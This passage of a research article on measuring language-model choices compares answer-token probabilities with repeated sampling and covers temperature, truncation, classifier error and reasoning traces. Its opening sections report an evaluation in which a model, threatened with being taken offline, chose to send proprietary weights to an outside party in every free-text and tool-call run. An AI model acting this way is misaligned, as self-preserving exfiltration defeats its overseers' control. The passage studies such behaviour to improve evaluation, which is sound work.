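**Adding a story.** Jaipersaud and Creager next placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios and again asked for a letter. The margins moved strongly towards refusal:

margin with story ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × margin without story

If harm has a probability of 0.993 in the short prompt (a margin of 5), the formula predicts a probability of about 0.12 in the story (a margin of about −2.03). For harm and refusal to be equally likely in the story, the probability of harm in the short prompt would have to be about 0.999. The order of the conflicts changed less than the probabilities did, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the margins, where 1 would mean an identical order. An evaluator could therefore use the short prompt to pick out conflicts worth testing further, but not to predict how often the model would choose harm in a realistic setting.

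**Changing the form of the answer.** With the same stories, the average probability of harm was 37.5% when the model had to give a letter. When it described its next step in a sentence, 47.8% of responses were harmful, and when it had to call one of five tools, 73.8% were. The last increase occurred because more of the responses that resolved the conflict were harmful (84.9%, up from 52.1%), even though slightly fewer responses resolved it (86.9%, down from 91.7%).

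The conflict over being taken offline shows how large the gap can be. In the short prompt, the letter for harm had an average probability of 0.84. In the story, it was below 0.001 in all ten versions of the prompt. But when the model described its next step in words, all ten responses were harmful, and so were all ten tool calls.

The forced-choice prompt's wording, as well as its answer format, may have made refusal more likely. Just before the choice, it described the act as a transfer of proprietary weights to "an unauthorized outside party". The other two prompts mentioned the restriction in the story but didn't repeat it next to the request for an action, and the model wrote that it would send "the Orion checkpoint bundle" to a review panel. Testing whether the wording mattered would require a free-text prompt that also names the harm at the end.

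Finally, Jaipersaud and Creager tested the model as an agent, with a simulated mailbox and tools. They ran three versions of the task 1,880 times each. In the first, all the messages were already open, with a note that the harmful act was the only way to keep the goal. The second left out the note. In the third, the model had to find and open the messages itself. The table shows their figures and shares calculated from them.

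| Version of the task | Resolved | Harmful, of those resolved | Harmful, of all runs | Refused, of all runs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages open, harm named | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% |
| Messages open | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% | 33.1% | 41.5% |
| Messages unopened | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% | 13.0% | 84.2% |

The model in the last row refused to do harm in only 13.0% of runs and usually neither refused nor did harm, so its 2.8% harm rate doesn't mainly reflect refusals. In one run it listed its messages, opened an unrelated one and ended the task because no action seemed necessary. It hadn't read about the threat to its goal, so the run gives little evidence of how it would have weighed the goal against the harm. A more thorough model with the same preferences could do harm more often because it would find the conflict more often.

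The harmful share of resolved runs also fell, from 59.0% to 17.6%. If the model had still resolved 76.8% of runs, this fall alone would have brought the harm rate to about 13.5%. But in the hardest version the model never resolved 25 of the 94 conflicts, so the 17.6% covers a different mix of conflicts than the 59.0%. The fall in the resolution rate held up when the researchers allowed for a different selection of goals and harms, but the fall in the harmful share may not extend beyond the ones tested.

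The labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 30 runs and agreed with the judge on 25. They agreed on all ten runs from the version with unopened messages, but on only six of ten from the version with open messages and no note. The finding that most runs in the hardest version ended without a resolution is therefore more reliable than the exact rates in the middle row.

### When to use token probabilities as the yardstick

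Answer-token probabilities are the right measure of which of two labels a model would give in reply to one exact prompt, provided the model answers with a label straight away. For example, *Social Priors* (2026) told models to write A or B on the first line and then complete the task they had picked. It read the choice from the probabilities of the two letters, with the tasks listed in both orders. Since the instructions put the letter first, its probability should be close to how often the model would pick that task. An evaluator can check this by letting the model finish a sample of its replies.

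The total probability on the labels limits how wrong the rescaled answer-token probability can be. Let m be the total and p the answer-token probability of A. If a reply that starts with a label always means that option, the share of all replies choosing A lies between m × p and m × p + (1 − m). For p = 0.8, that range is 0.76 to 0.81 when m = 0.95, but 0.40 to 0.90 when m = 0.5, which is too wide to show which option the model chooses more often. Guo and colleagues treat a median total below 0.5 as a failure, but an evaluator who wants to know how closely repeated sampling tracks the hidden probability needs a total much nearer to 1.

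Even a high total doesn't show a preference if the options begin with the same token. This can happen with numbers because some models write a space before every digit, so the evaluator measures the probability of the space. Guo and colleagues recommend checking that the options' first tokens differ in the actual prompt, and reading the model's unrestricted output. The evaluator has to repeat these checks after adding a prefix.

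For free-text answers, evaluators should measure the share of full replies that express each choice, counting refusals and unclear replies separately. For agents, they should measure what the agents do and how often they reach the decision at all. Token probabilities from a short prompt can help an evaluator choose which cases to test, but the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct give no reason to trust them as estimates of how often an agent will act. Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly in forced choices, and the offers did not improve the models' writing.

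## How closely do repeated samples recover a hidden probability?

An evaluator who receives only text can estimate the hidden probability of an answer by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer appears. If a model gives A (metaphors) a probability of 0.8 and B (sorting) 0.2, about 80 of 100 replies will be A. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of replies and how the API samples them. With free-text answers, it also depends on how reliably the evaluator can tell which option the model chose in each reply.

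### The estimate and its random error

The evaluator sends the prompt n times, each time in a new conversation, and counts the k replies that choose A. The estimate is the sampling frequency:

p̂ = k / n

If every reply is A with probability p, the average of p̂ over many such experiments is exactly p, so the estimate is unbiased. A single reply, scored 1 for A and 0 for B, has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent replies divides that variance by n, and its square root is the standard error:

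SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.04. About 95% of such experiments give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.08, of the true probability. Narrowing this margin to 0.01 takes 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.01², or about 6,100 replies.

The formula is unreliable when counts are small or one-sided. If all ten replies are A, it gives a standard error of zero, even though p could still be below 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this. Its lower end is the value of p at which k or more As would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the value at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For ten As out of ten, it runs from 0.69 to 1. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to protect exercises against AI cheating, uses a Clopper–Pearson bound with 30 calls.

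The table shows how closely different numbers of replies recover the hidden probability when 80% of them are A. For a behaviour that never appears in the replies, the last column gives the highest rate at which it would still have a 5% chance of staying unseen.

| Replies | Of which A | 95% interval for p | Same interval as a logit margin | Highest rate if a behaviour never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
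| 10 | 8 | 0.44 to 0.97 | −0.23 to 3.66 | 26% |
| 30 | 24 | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.47 to 2.48 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.89 to 1.93 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.77 to 0.82 | 1.23 to 1.55 | 0.3% |

Ten replies are too few to establish that the model favours A. A hundred are enough, but they leave the logit margin uncertain by about a factor of two. Sampling is especially poor at measuring strong preferences. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to very different logit margins, 4.6 and 6.9, but 100 replies would all be A 37% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. An evaluator with logprobs could usually tell the two apart in one call.

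Evaluators should divide their calls between the two option orders. With 50 calls in each order, they can estimate the average over both orders about as precisely as they could estimate the probability for a single order with 100 calls. Comparing the two orders also reveals a bias towards a letter or position.

### Answers that hardly ever appear

Suppose a behaviour never occurs in 300 replies. If its probability in each reply is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

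The same reasoning gives the number of replies needed to see a rare behaviour at least once. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses the formula to predict how often at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a behaviour occurs in one in 10,000 replies, an evaluator needs to sample about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the evaluator would probably have seen it only a few times, so the estimate of its rate would be very rough.

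The formula assumes that p is the same for every reply. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* also allows for success rates that differ between questions, and evaluators looking for rare behaviour need to allow for similar differences between prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 replies to one prompt and never in reply to nine others. Its average rate across the ten prompts is one in 10,000. If the evaluator picks one prompt at random and sends it 30,000 times, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 10%. Sending each prompt 3,000 times raises the chance to 95%.

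Much rarer outputs require methods that use a model's internals, and even these can be far off. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the errors of two estimators typically varied between tokens by a factor of at least four.

### Correcting for temperature

Counting estimates the probability of an answer at the temperature the API used. If the evaluator knows this temperature and each answer is a single token, a simple correction recovers the margin at T = 1. The sampler divides the margin by T, so the evaluator multiplies by it:

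estimated margin = T × ln(number of As / number of Bs)

For example, 94 As and 6 Bs at T = 0.5 give a margin of 0.5 × 2.751 = 1.376, which converts to a probability of 0.798.

The correction needs at least one B, and low temperatures make that unlikely. Huang and Diggans asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to name one destination for a trip from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, all 300 replies named Chicago's O'Hare airport. At 1.0, 97% named O'Hare and 3% named Midway, Chicago's other main airport. If a single token separated the two airports, odds of 97 to 3 at 1.0 would become about 35 million to 1 at 0.2, and no realistic number of calls would have revealed Midway.

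Raising the temperature can help for the same reason. A model that gives A a probability of 0.999 answers B about once in 1,000 replies at T = 1 but about 3% of the time at T = 2. An evaluator can collect replies at the higher temperature, discard those that start with neither label, and correct the ratio of A to B for the temperature. This does not recover the share of replies that start with a label at T = 1, because the temperature also changes how often every other opening appears.

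Before relying on the correction, an evaluator should check that it can predict results at one temperature from results at another. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) asked a model to name the single best album. *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90% of the replies at a temperature of 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0. If the choice had depended on one token, the 90% would have implied 79% at 1.3 and 71% at 2.0. The gap could be due to chance, to titles being several tokens long, or to the service not applying the requested temperature.

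The correction does not work for free text, where each choice has several wordings. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable wording, which may belong to the less probable choice. In the earlier example, metaphors had four wordings with a probability of 0.15 each and sorting had two with 0.20 each, so the model chose metaphors 60% of the time. If each wording is treated as one token, a temperature of 0.5 lowers this to 53%, and the correction moves the estimate further from 60%, to 51%. At a temperature of 0.25, the model chooses metaphors only 39% of the time. Evaluators who count free-text answers should therefore sample at T = 1 wherever they can.

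### Why unknown truncation can't be undone

Many samplers exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one.

In the running example at T = 1, a top-p threshold of 0.79 removes B because A's probability of 0.8 already exceeds it. At a threshold of 0.81, the set also includes B, and the replies split 80 to 20. An evaluator who sees only As and doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether B has a probability of 0.2, 0.0001 or even 0.49, since a threshold of 0.5 would also remove B if A had 0.51. More calls don't help, because B will never appear. If the evaluator knows the threshold is 0.79 and sampling returns only A, they learn that A has a probability of at least 0.79. When both labels remain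 in the set, truncation doesn't change their ratio.

Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to infer these settings from text in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*. They used prompts with many plausible answers and counted how many different ones came back. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the roll of a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. They compared such results with the distributions of GPT-3 models to estimate the top-p threshold. Their estimates from four prompts ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and averaged 0.81.

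This range is too wide to correct the running example, since truncation removes B at 0.74 but keeps it at 0.86. Ippolito and colleagues could not check their answer against ChatGPT's real setting, and they noted that the model might simply have had an uneven distribution. Their method was more accurate when they set the truncation themselves. On four open models with top-k settings between 1 and 500, its estimate was within 5 of the true k in 71% to 81% of tests. But they needed a good approximation of the hidden distribution to infer a top-p threshold, and that distribution is what an evaluator is trying to measure.

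*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 200 calls to GPT-4o per condition with temperature and top_p both set to 1, which are the settings to use where an API allows them. When a model accepts only its default settings, evaluators depend on the provider to document them.

### Calls that are not independent draws

The standard error formula is valid only if no reply affects another. Asking 100 times in the same conversation violates this condition because the earlier answers stay in the context and may lead the model to repeat or vary them, so each call needs a fresh context.

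The API can also make calls depend on each other without the evaluator knowing. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a service may return a stored reply to a repeated prompt or reuse the random seed, which makes a model look far more certain than it is. If a cache returned each of 20 draws five times, 100 calls would contain only 20 independent replies, and the standard error would be 0.09 instead of 0.04. Long free-text replies help detect this, since a model sampling at T = 1 would rarely write the same paragraph twice. Prompt caching, which reuses the computation on the user's input, is harmless because the sampler still draws a new answer.

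A service may route calls to several models. If half the calls reach a model that chooses A with probability 0.8 and half reach one that chooses it with probability 0.4, the frequency will be close to 0.6, which matches neither model. A model update during a study has the same effect. When logprobs are available, an evaluator can check for such changes using Chauvin and colleagues' method of requesting a single token many times and comparing its average logprob between two batches. With text alone, an evaluator can repeat a control question at the start and end of the study. But with 100 replies each time and a probability near 0.8, only a difference of about 0.11 or more would be distinguishable from chance.

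Small fluctuations between identical calls matter less. If the hidden probability moves around an average of 0.8, the share of A answers still estimates that average. *Fighting Fire with Fire* relies on the same relationship when it averages the probabilities an API reports over repeated calls. It counts answers instead when the reported probabilities are missing or unusable, are rescaled over the displayed tokens, or don't match how the API draws answers.

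For a model that reasons first, counting measures how often each answer follows its reasoning, which need not match any answer-token probability without it.

### Tests against known probabilities

Researchers can check the method on models whose token probabilities they can see. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, which develops a test of whether one model derives from another. The test relies on models retaining recent training text better than older text, so it needs the probability a model assigns to passages from the training data. To simulate an API that returns only text, they gave OLMo-7B, an open-weight model, 16-token openings from three million training passages. They sampled the next token up to 16 times per opening and counted how often it matched the next token in the passage.

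They then compared the order of these estimates with the order of the true logprobs. The rank correlation was 0.71 with one sample per opening, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16, where 1 would mean an identical order.

These correlations show that a few samples can rank many cases well, but they are a poor measure of each estimate's accuracy. With one sample, every estimate is 0 or 1, and the correlation is still 0.71. Some continuations in ordinary text are almost certain and others almost impossible, so even crude estimates can separate them. With 16 samples, the estimate for a token with a probability of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.1, so it would take many more to rank tasks whose true probabilities all lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

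In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) compared the two methods on opinions instead of training text. They had models play 100 characters and answer 30 questions from a moral psychology questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. For five OpenAI models, they read the probabilities of the six digits and used these to calculate how the ratings should vary at different temperatures. They also asked smaller models in the group each question 50 times per character at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2.

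The two methods were "in good agreement" on two summary scores, one based on how much a character's ratings varied between repetitions and the other on how much the average ratings varied between characters. This is good evidence that counting had no large systematic error in these models, and that the temperature formula worked on a real API. It doesn't show that 50 replies are enough for a single question, because the scores average over up to 3,000 combinations of character and question, which cancels much of the random error. For one combination, if a rating's true probability were 0.8, an estimate from 50 replies would have a standard error of 0.057.

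OpenAI returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so the probabilities in this comparison were slightly incomplete. When a digit was missing, Costa and colleagues gave it the lowest logprob on the list. The cutoff had little effect on the scores, since giving missing digits practically no probability instead changed the first score by less than 0.004 and the second by less than 0.0001.

The benchmark's main results cover 15 models and use ten replies per question at a temperature of 0.1. If a model gives one rating a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at T = 1, the odds at 0.1 are about a million to one, so all ten replies will almost certainly agree. A model can therefore look perfectly consistent in this benchmark even though its answers would vary at T = 1.

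In their choice-to-action experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager drew the model's letters from probabilities they had already read, so the experiment is not another test of counting.

With more than two possible answers, researchers often measure the gap between observed and known probabilities as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Even a perfect sampler produces a distance above zero by chance. With six equally likely answers and 200 calls, that distance averages about 0.06, so a study that reports 0.06 has found no evidence of a mismatch.

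Logprobs have a bigger advantage when answers are long. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) bounds the number of queries needed to estimate the distance between two models' distributions over texts of n tokens. With samples alone, the bound grows as n²K/ε², where K is the number of tokens available at each step and ε is the acceptable error. With logits, it grows as (n + n²σ²)/ε², where σ² measures the noise in the returned values. For texts of ten tokens, with 20 available tokens per step and negligible noise, the first expression is 200 times the second.

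Sampling one-letter answers is rarely too expensive. Kuditipudi and colleagues quote May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini of $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, 30,000 one-token replies to a 200-token prompt would have cost about $2.45. Tasks that need thousands of tokens per reply cost far more.

Evaluators can test their setup on an open-weight model before using it on a closed one. They could ask 100 questions through the same code, calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for each, and count how many intervals contain the known probability. If far fewer than 95 do, something in the sampling or counting is wrong.

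### From free text to counts

An evaluator has to sort free-text answers by meaning before counting them. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), for example, groups answers such as "umbrella" and "parasol" before calculating their probabilities.

Such a count estimates what Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, call the action likelihood. This is the total probability of all replies that express a given action. Nobody can list all those replies, so the researchers sampled some and sorted them by the action they expressed. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios with two possible actions each. In 680 of the scenarios, such as one about whether to help a terminally ill parent die, neither action was clearly right.

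The researchers asked about each scenario in three formats: choose A or B, repeat the preferred action, or say yes or no to a comparison. They used both option orders for each format, which made six versions of each question. They sampled ten replies per version for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones, at a temperature of 1 and with a fresh context each time. A program then compared each reply with the expected answers, checking first for an exact match, then for a common variation, and finally for matching word stems. The model's score for a scenario was the average over the six versions.

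Sixty replies per scenario give a reasonable estimate of the average, but five or ten provide little information about any one version. For example, five identical replies are compatible with a probability as low as 0.48 of giving that reply.

Replies that choose neither action are harder to handle. Scherrer and colleagues told models not to refuse and excluded invalid answers. If one version of a question produced no valid answer, they gave each action a likelihood of 0.5. A model that refuses all six versions therefore gets the same score as one that chooses each action equally often. Invalid answers made up around 1% of replies for most models, but several refused more often in the ambiguous scenarios. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also takes 60 samples per scenario and keeps the 0.5 rule. It uses a second language model to classify replies that simple rules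 can't sort, and it labels refusals and invalid answers separately so readers can see how common they are.

Leaving out unclear replies also affects averages over wordings. Suppose one wording produces 8 replies that choose metaphors and 2 that choose sorting, while another produces 1 of each and 8 that choose neither. Adding up the counts gives metaphors 9 of 12 clear choices, or 0.75. Averaging the metaphor shares for each wording, 0.8 and 0.5, gives 0.65. Jaipersaud and Creager add up the counts, which gives more weight to wordings that produce clear choices. Either method is defensible, but evaluators should say which one they used.

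Even a careful classifier makes mistakes, and these can bias the frequency however many replies the evaluator collects. Let a be the share of true A replies that the classifier labels A, and b the share of true B replies that it wrongly labels A. The observed frequency f and the corrected one are then:

f = a × p + b × (1 − p)

p = (f − b) / (a − b)

If the true share is 0.8 and the classifier correctly labels 90% of As but also labels 2% of Bs as A, the observed frequency will settle at 0.724. With 6,100 replies, the interval would extend about 0.01 on each side of 0.724 and exclude 0.8. The formula recovers 0.8 if the evaluator knows a and b.

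Researchers have to estimate those error rates by labelling some of the replies by hand, and the estimates are very uncertain when they label only a few. The 83% agreement that Jaipersaud and Creager found in their check of 30 runs has a 95% interval from 65% to 94%. In a simpler case with two options and equal error rates, an observed frequency of 0.70 would mean a true share of 1 if the classifier were right 70% of the time, 0.80 if it were right 83% of the time, and 0.73 if it were right 94% of the time. In that case, the uncertainty about the classifier would be larger than the sampling error from 100 replies.

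Classifier errors distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in one reply in 1,000 and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the measured rate will be about 11 in 1,000, and ten of those 11 will be false alarms. A person can correct this by reading every flagged reply. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of unflagged replies. If the classifier misses half of the misbehaving replies, 300 replies without a flag show only that the rate is below about 2%, rather than the 1% they would show if it missed none.

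## What changes when a model reasons before it answers?

A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers, so its answer depends on the trace as well as the prompt. Because the sampler draws every token of the trace at random, two calls with the same prompt can produce different traces, and the probability of the same answer label can be very different after each trace.

### The average over reasoning traces

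The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the traces the model might write, weighted by how likely each trace is:

P(answer) = Σ P(trace) × P(answer, given trace)

Suppose a reasoning model chooses between metaphors (A) and sorting (B). In 70% of its traces, the reasoning leads to metaphors, and A then has a probability of 0.99. The other 30% lead to sorting and give A a probability of 0.01. The overall probability of A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696.

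When a model reasons before answering, a single call doesn't show its overall probability of choosing A, which is 0.696 here. Even if the API returned a logprob for A at the end of the trace, it would correspond to a probability of 0.99 in some calls and 0.01 in others. Repeated sampling estimates the overall probability because each call draws a new trace and then an answer, so about 70 of 100 replies choose A.

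An evaluator with logprobs from many calls could also average the probabilities of A. This would be barely more efficient than counting answers, since nearly all the variation is between traces. In this example, 95 calls with logprobs are about as precise as 100 without. The evaluator would have to average the probabilities themselves. Averaging logprobs or logit margins and then converting the result to a probability gives wrong estimates, 0.25 for the logprobs of A and 0.86 for the logit margins.

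Counting replies can't show whether the uncertainty arises during the reasoning or remains until the final token. The replies would split about 70 to 30 if each trace settled the choice and about 70% of traces settled on A. They would split the same way if every trace left A with a probability of 0.696 at the final token. Logprobs from a few calls would distinguish these two cases.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying one trace is inadequate for understanding a reasoning model, because the model defines a distribution over many. In one case, they had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, decide whether to interview a job candidate. They ran each prompt 100 times and selected eight prompts whose answers varied. On these, the model said yes in 46.3% of runs on average. Because they chose the prompts for their variability, the figure doesn't show how common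 such splits are. But an evaluator who ran one of these prompts only once could easily record a firm yes or no when the model is close to evenly split.

The temperature correction for one-letter answers doesn't work when a model reasons first, because temperature affects every token of the trace and can change which traces the model writes. Limits on reply length can also bias the count of answers. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tried to test Qwen3.5-9B through a paid API and got no answers with limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and answers in only 59% of calls with a limit of 8,192. In the example above, if half of the traces leading to sorting ran past the limit, metaphors would make up 82% of the remaining answers instead of 70%. Evaluators should report how many replies hit the limit.

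### How settled the answer is by the end of the trace

Bahuguna measured probabilities far more extreme than 0.99 and 0.01. He gave Qwen2.5-7B, an older open-weight model without special training in reasoning, the 198 graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark. The model wrote out its working before choosing one of four options, and he sampled 64 replies per question. Even in replies that disagreed with the model's most common answer to the same question, the chosen letter's median margin over the nearest other letter was at least 20.4, or odds of roughly 780 million to one.

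The model was therefore almost certain of its letter even when another run of the same prompt gave a different one. Bahuguna infers that the answer varies because the written reasoning varies between runs, though he didn't observe when the answer became fixed. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a logprob taken after written reasoning doesn't measure how often the model would give that answer.

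These margins gave a little information about which questions the model got right. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct replies and 76.2% of incorrect ones had a margin above 10. But Bahuguna found no detectable difference between correct and incorrect replies to the same question, so the margin didn't help to choose between conflicting replies.

Two other studies suggest that reasoning raises confidence whether or not the answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) interrupted the reasoning traces of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and measured the probability of its eventual answer at each point. That probability rose at a similar rate for right and wrong answers. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) compared direct answers with answers after reasoning and found that confidence rose more when the answer was wrong.

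### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models and ordinary models usually differ in training too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem with Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. The study tested the 8B and 32B versions in both modes, along with two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, eight models each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

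With reasoning off, the Qwen3 models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem on average, compared with about 6,300 with reasoning on. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with shorter working, not with immediate answers. Results in both modes average over the text that precedes the answer.

Althoubi asked how often a model's wrong answers agree with each other. For a problem with n wrong answers, of which nₐ give the particular answer a, his collision index is:

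C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

The index is the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the sample are the same. If six of eight replies are wrong, and four of those are C and two are D, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. If all six were C, it would be 1. The table shows the average index for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Answer format | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
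|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | Open | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | Open | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. On MATH-500, the 8B model produced 522 distinct answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on.

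Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the errors in the two modes came from different problems. When Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Six of the nine differences, taken individually, were too uncertain to rule out zero. The evidence is that all nine were in the same direction, and it comes from two sizes of one model family.

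Agreement among the replies still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.952 on MATH-500 for the 8B model with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on. Across the eight models, a measure of how spread out the eight answers were had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88. The same kind of measure applied to the probabilities at the answer token scored only between 0.45 and 0.62. This is good evidence for relying on sampled answers rather than the answer token's probability, at least for judging correctness.

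Turning reasoning on even reversed the relationship between an answer's logprob and its correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer is correct from six signals, including the answer's logprob and the agreement among replies. For the 8B model with reasoning off, the logprob's coefficient was +0.129, so a higher logprob predicted a correct answer. With reasoning on, the coefficient was −0.176, so a higher logprob predicted an error. The model's weights were the same in both modes. His explanation is that after reasoning, the logprob reflects how firmly the trace committed to an answer, which is a bad sign on problems the model gets wrong.

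The 32B model didn't show this reversal. Its coefficient was negative with reasoning off (−0.080) and on (−0.379). The coefficients come from a single fit without error ranges, and they describe what the logprob adds after the formula accounts for agreement and the other signals. If the logprob had been the only signal, its coefficient might still have had the right sign. But an evaluator who calibrated a model's logprobs with reasoning off has no reason to assume that the calibration holds with reasoning on.

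Token probabilities from the whole trace can be more informative than those from the answer alone. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that estimates based on the full sequence were better calibrated than those based on the answer for every model and mathematics dataset it tested. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used changes in uncertainty along the traces of small open-weight models to predict whether answers were correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. Evaluators can't use either method when a model's provider hides the trace and its logprobs.

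### When every reply agrees on a wrong answer

Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. For each question that a model got wrong at a temperature of 0, they sampled 15 more answers and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. Compared with smaller models, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

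They also tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. On science questions, it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers from errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.88, but the AUROC was only 0.46 for self-consistent errors. Some of this failure is expected, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and self-consistent errors are selected for having none. The more informative result is that larger models don't make fewer self-consistent errors.

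Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature (T) of 0.5, which makes samples more likely to agree than at T = 1. If a single token decides the answer and the wrong one has a probability of 0.8 at T = 1, 15 samples would all agree about 4% of the time at T = 1 but about 40% of the time at T = 0.5. Some of the errors they found to be self-consistent may therefore vary at T = 1.

Replies can also agree because of the order in which the answer options appear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 replies from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, collected by 53 people on a university course. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. To find out how much of the agreement came from option order, Ding took 48 questions and sampled 50 replies in the original order and in each of two random orders.

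GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content across all orders of the options on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models picked D about 15% of the time, although D was correct in a quarter of the original questions. The mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options, but with 48 questions the uncertainty ranges overlap. The changes in content are more direct evidence that position affected the answers, though some could come from questions where the replies were nearly tied.

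Ding's main study didn't include models trained to reason. Althoubi argues that position can't explain his results, because the weights and the option order were the same in both modes. But reasoning could strengthen a bias towards certain positions. A better argument against position as the explanation is that wrong answers also became more alike on open-ended mathematics problems, which have no options to order.

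### From agreement to preference

These studies all measure whether answers are correct, so applying their findings to preferences is an inference. The collision index, for example, has no direct equivalent for a choice between metaphors and sorting. The probability has the same structure in both cases, however. If a model picks metaphors in 96 of 100 replies after reasoning, the evaluator knows that its output is stable under that prompt but doesn't know why.

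The model may have a firm preference for metaphors. Or it may pick whichever option is listed first, which the evaluator can test by swapping the options. It may also tend to reason the same way each time. For example, because the prompt mentions "inventing", the model might start nearly every trace by considering which task is more creative, and then choose metaphors on that basis. All 96 replies would then repeat one line of thought, much as replies to a hard science question can repeat the same mistake.

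To help distinguish a habit from a preference, researchers can change what starts the reasoning, either by describing the tasks in neutral terms or by having the model begin work on one of them. More samples of the same prompt won't distinguish the two. If the model still chooses metaphors after these changes, the habit is at least broad enough to look like a disposition. On a dispositional theory of desire, a tendency that persisted across enough settings might itself be the preference.

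It is also unclear whether reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same choice when there is no right answer. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite with random numbers. When asked to draw evenly from 1 to 100, Qwen3 gave only 42 with reasoning off, a stronger bias than with reasoning on. A model answering without reasoning can therefore give the same answer every time merely out of habit.

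### Choices with reasoning on and off

Researchers have only recently compared preferences in the two modes directly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about the world, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. They ran every comparison 20 times, 10 times in each option order. A model passed a test case if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one against the same alternative. They also counted the cases with a statistically reliable trend.

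| Model | Cases passed, off | Cases passed, on | Reliable trend, off | Reliable trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
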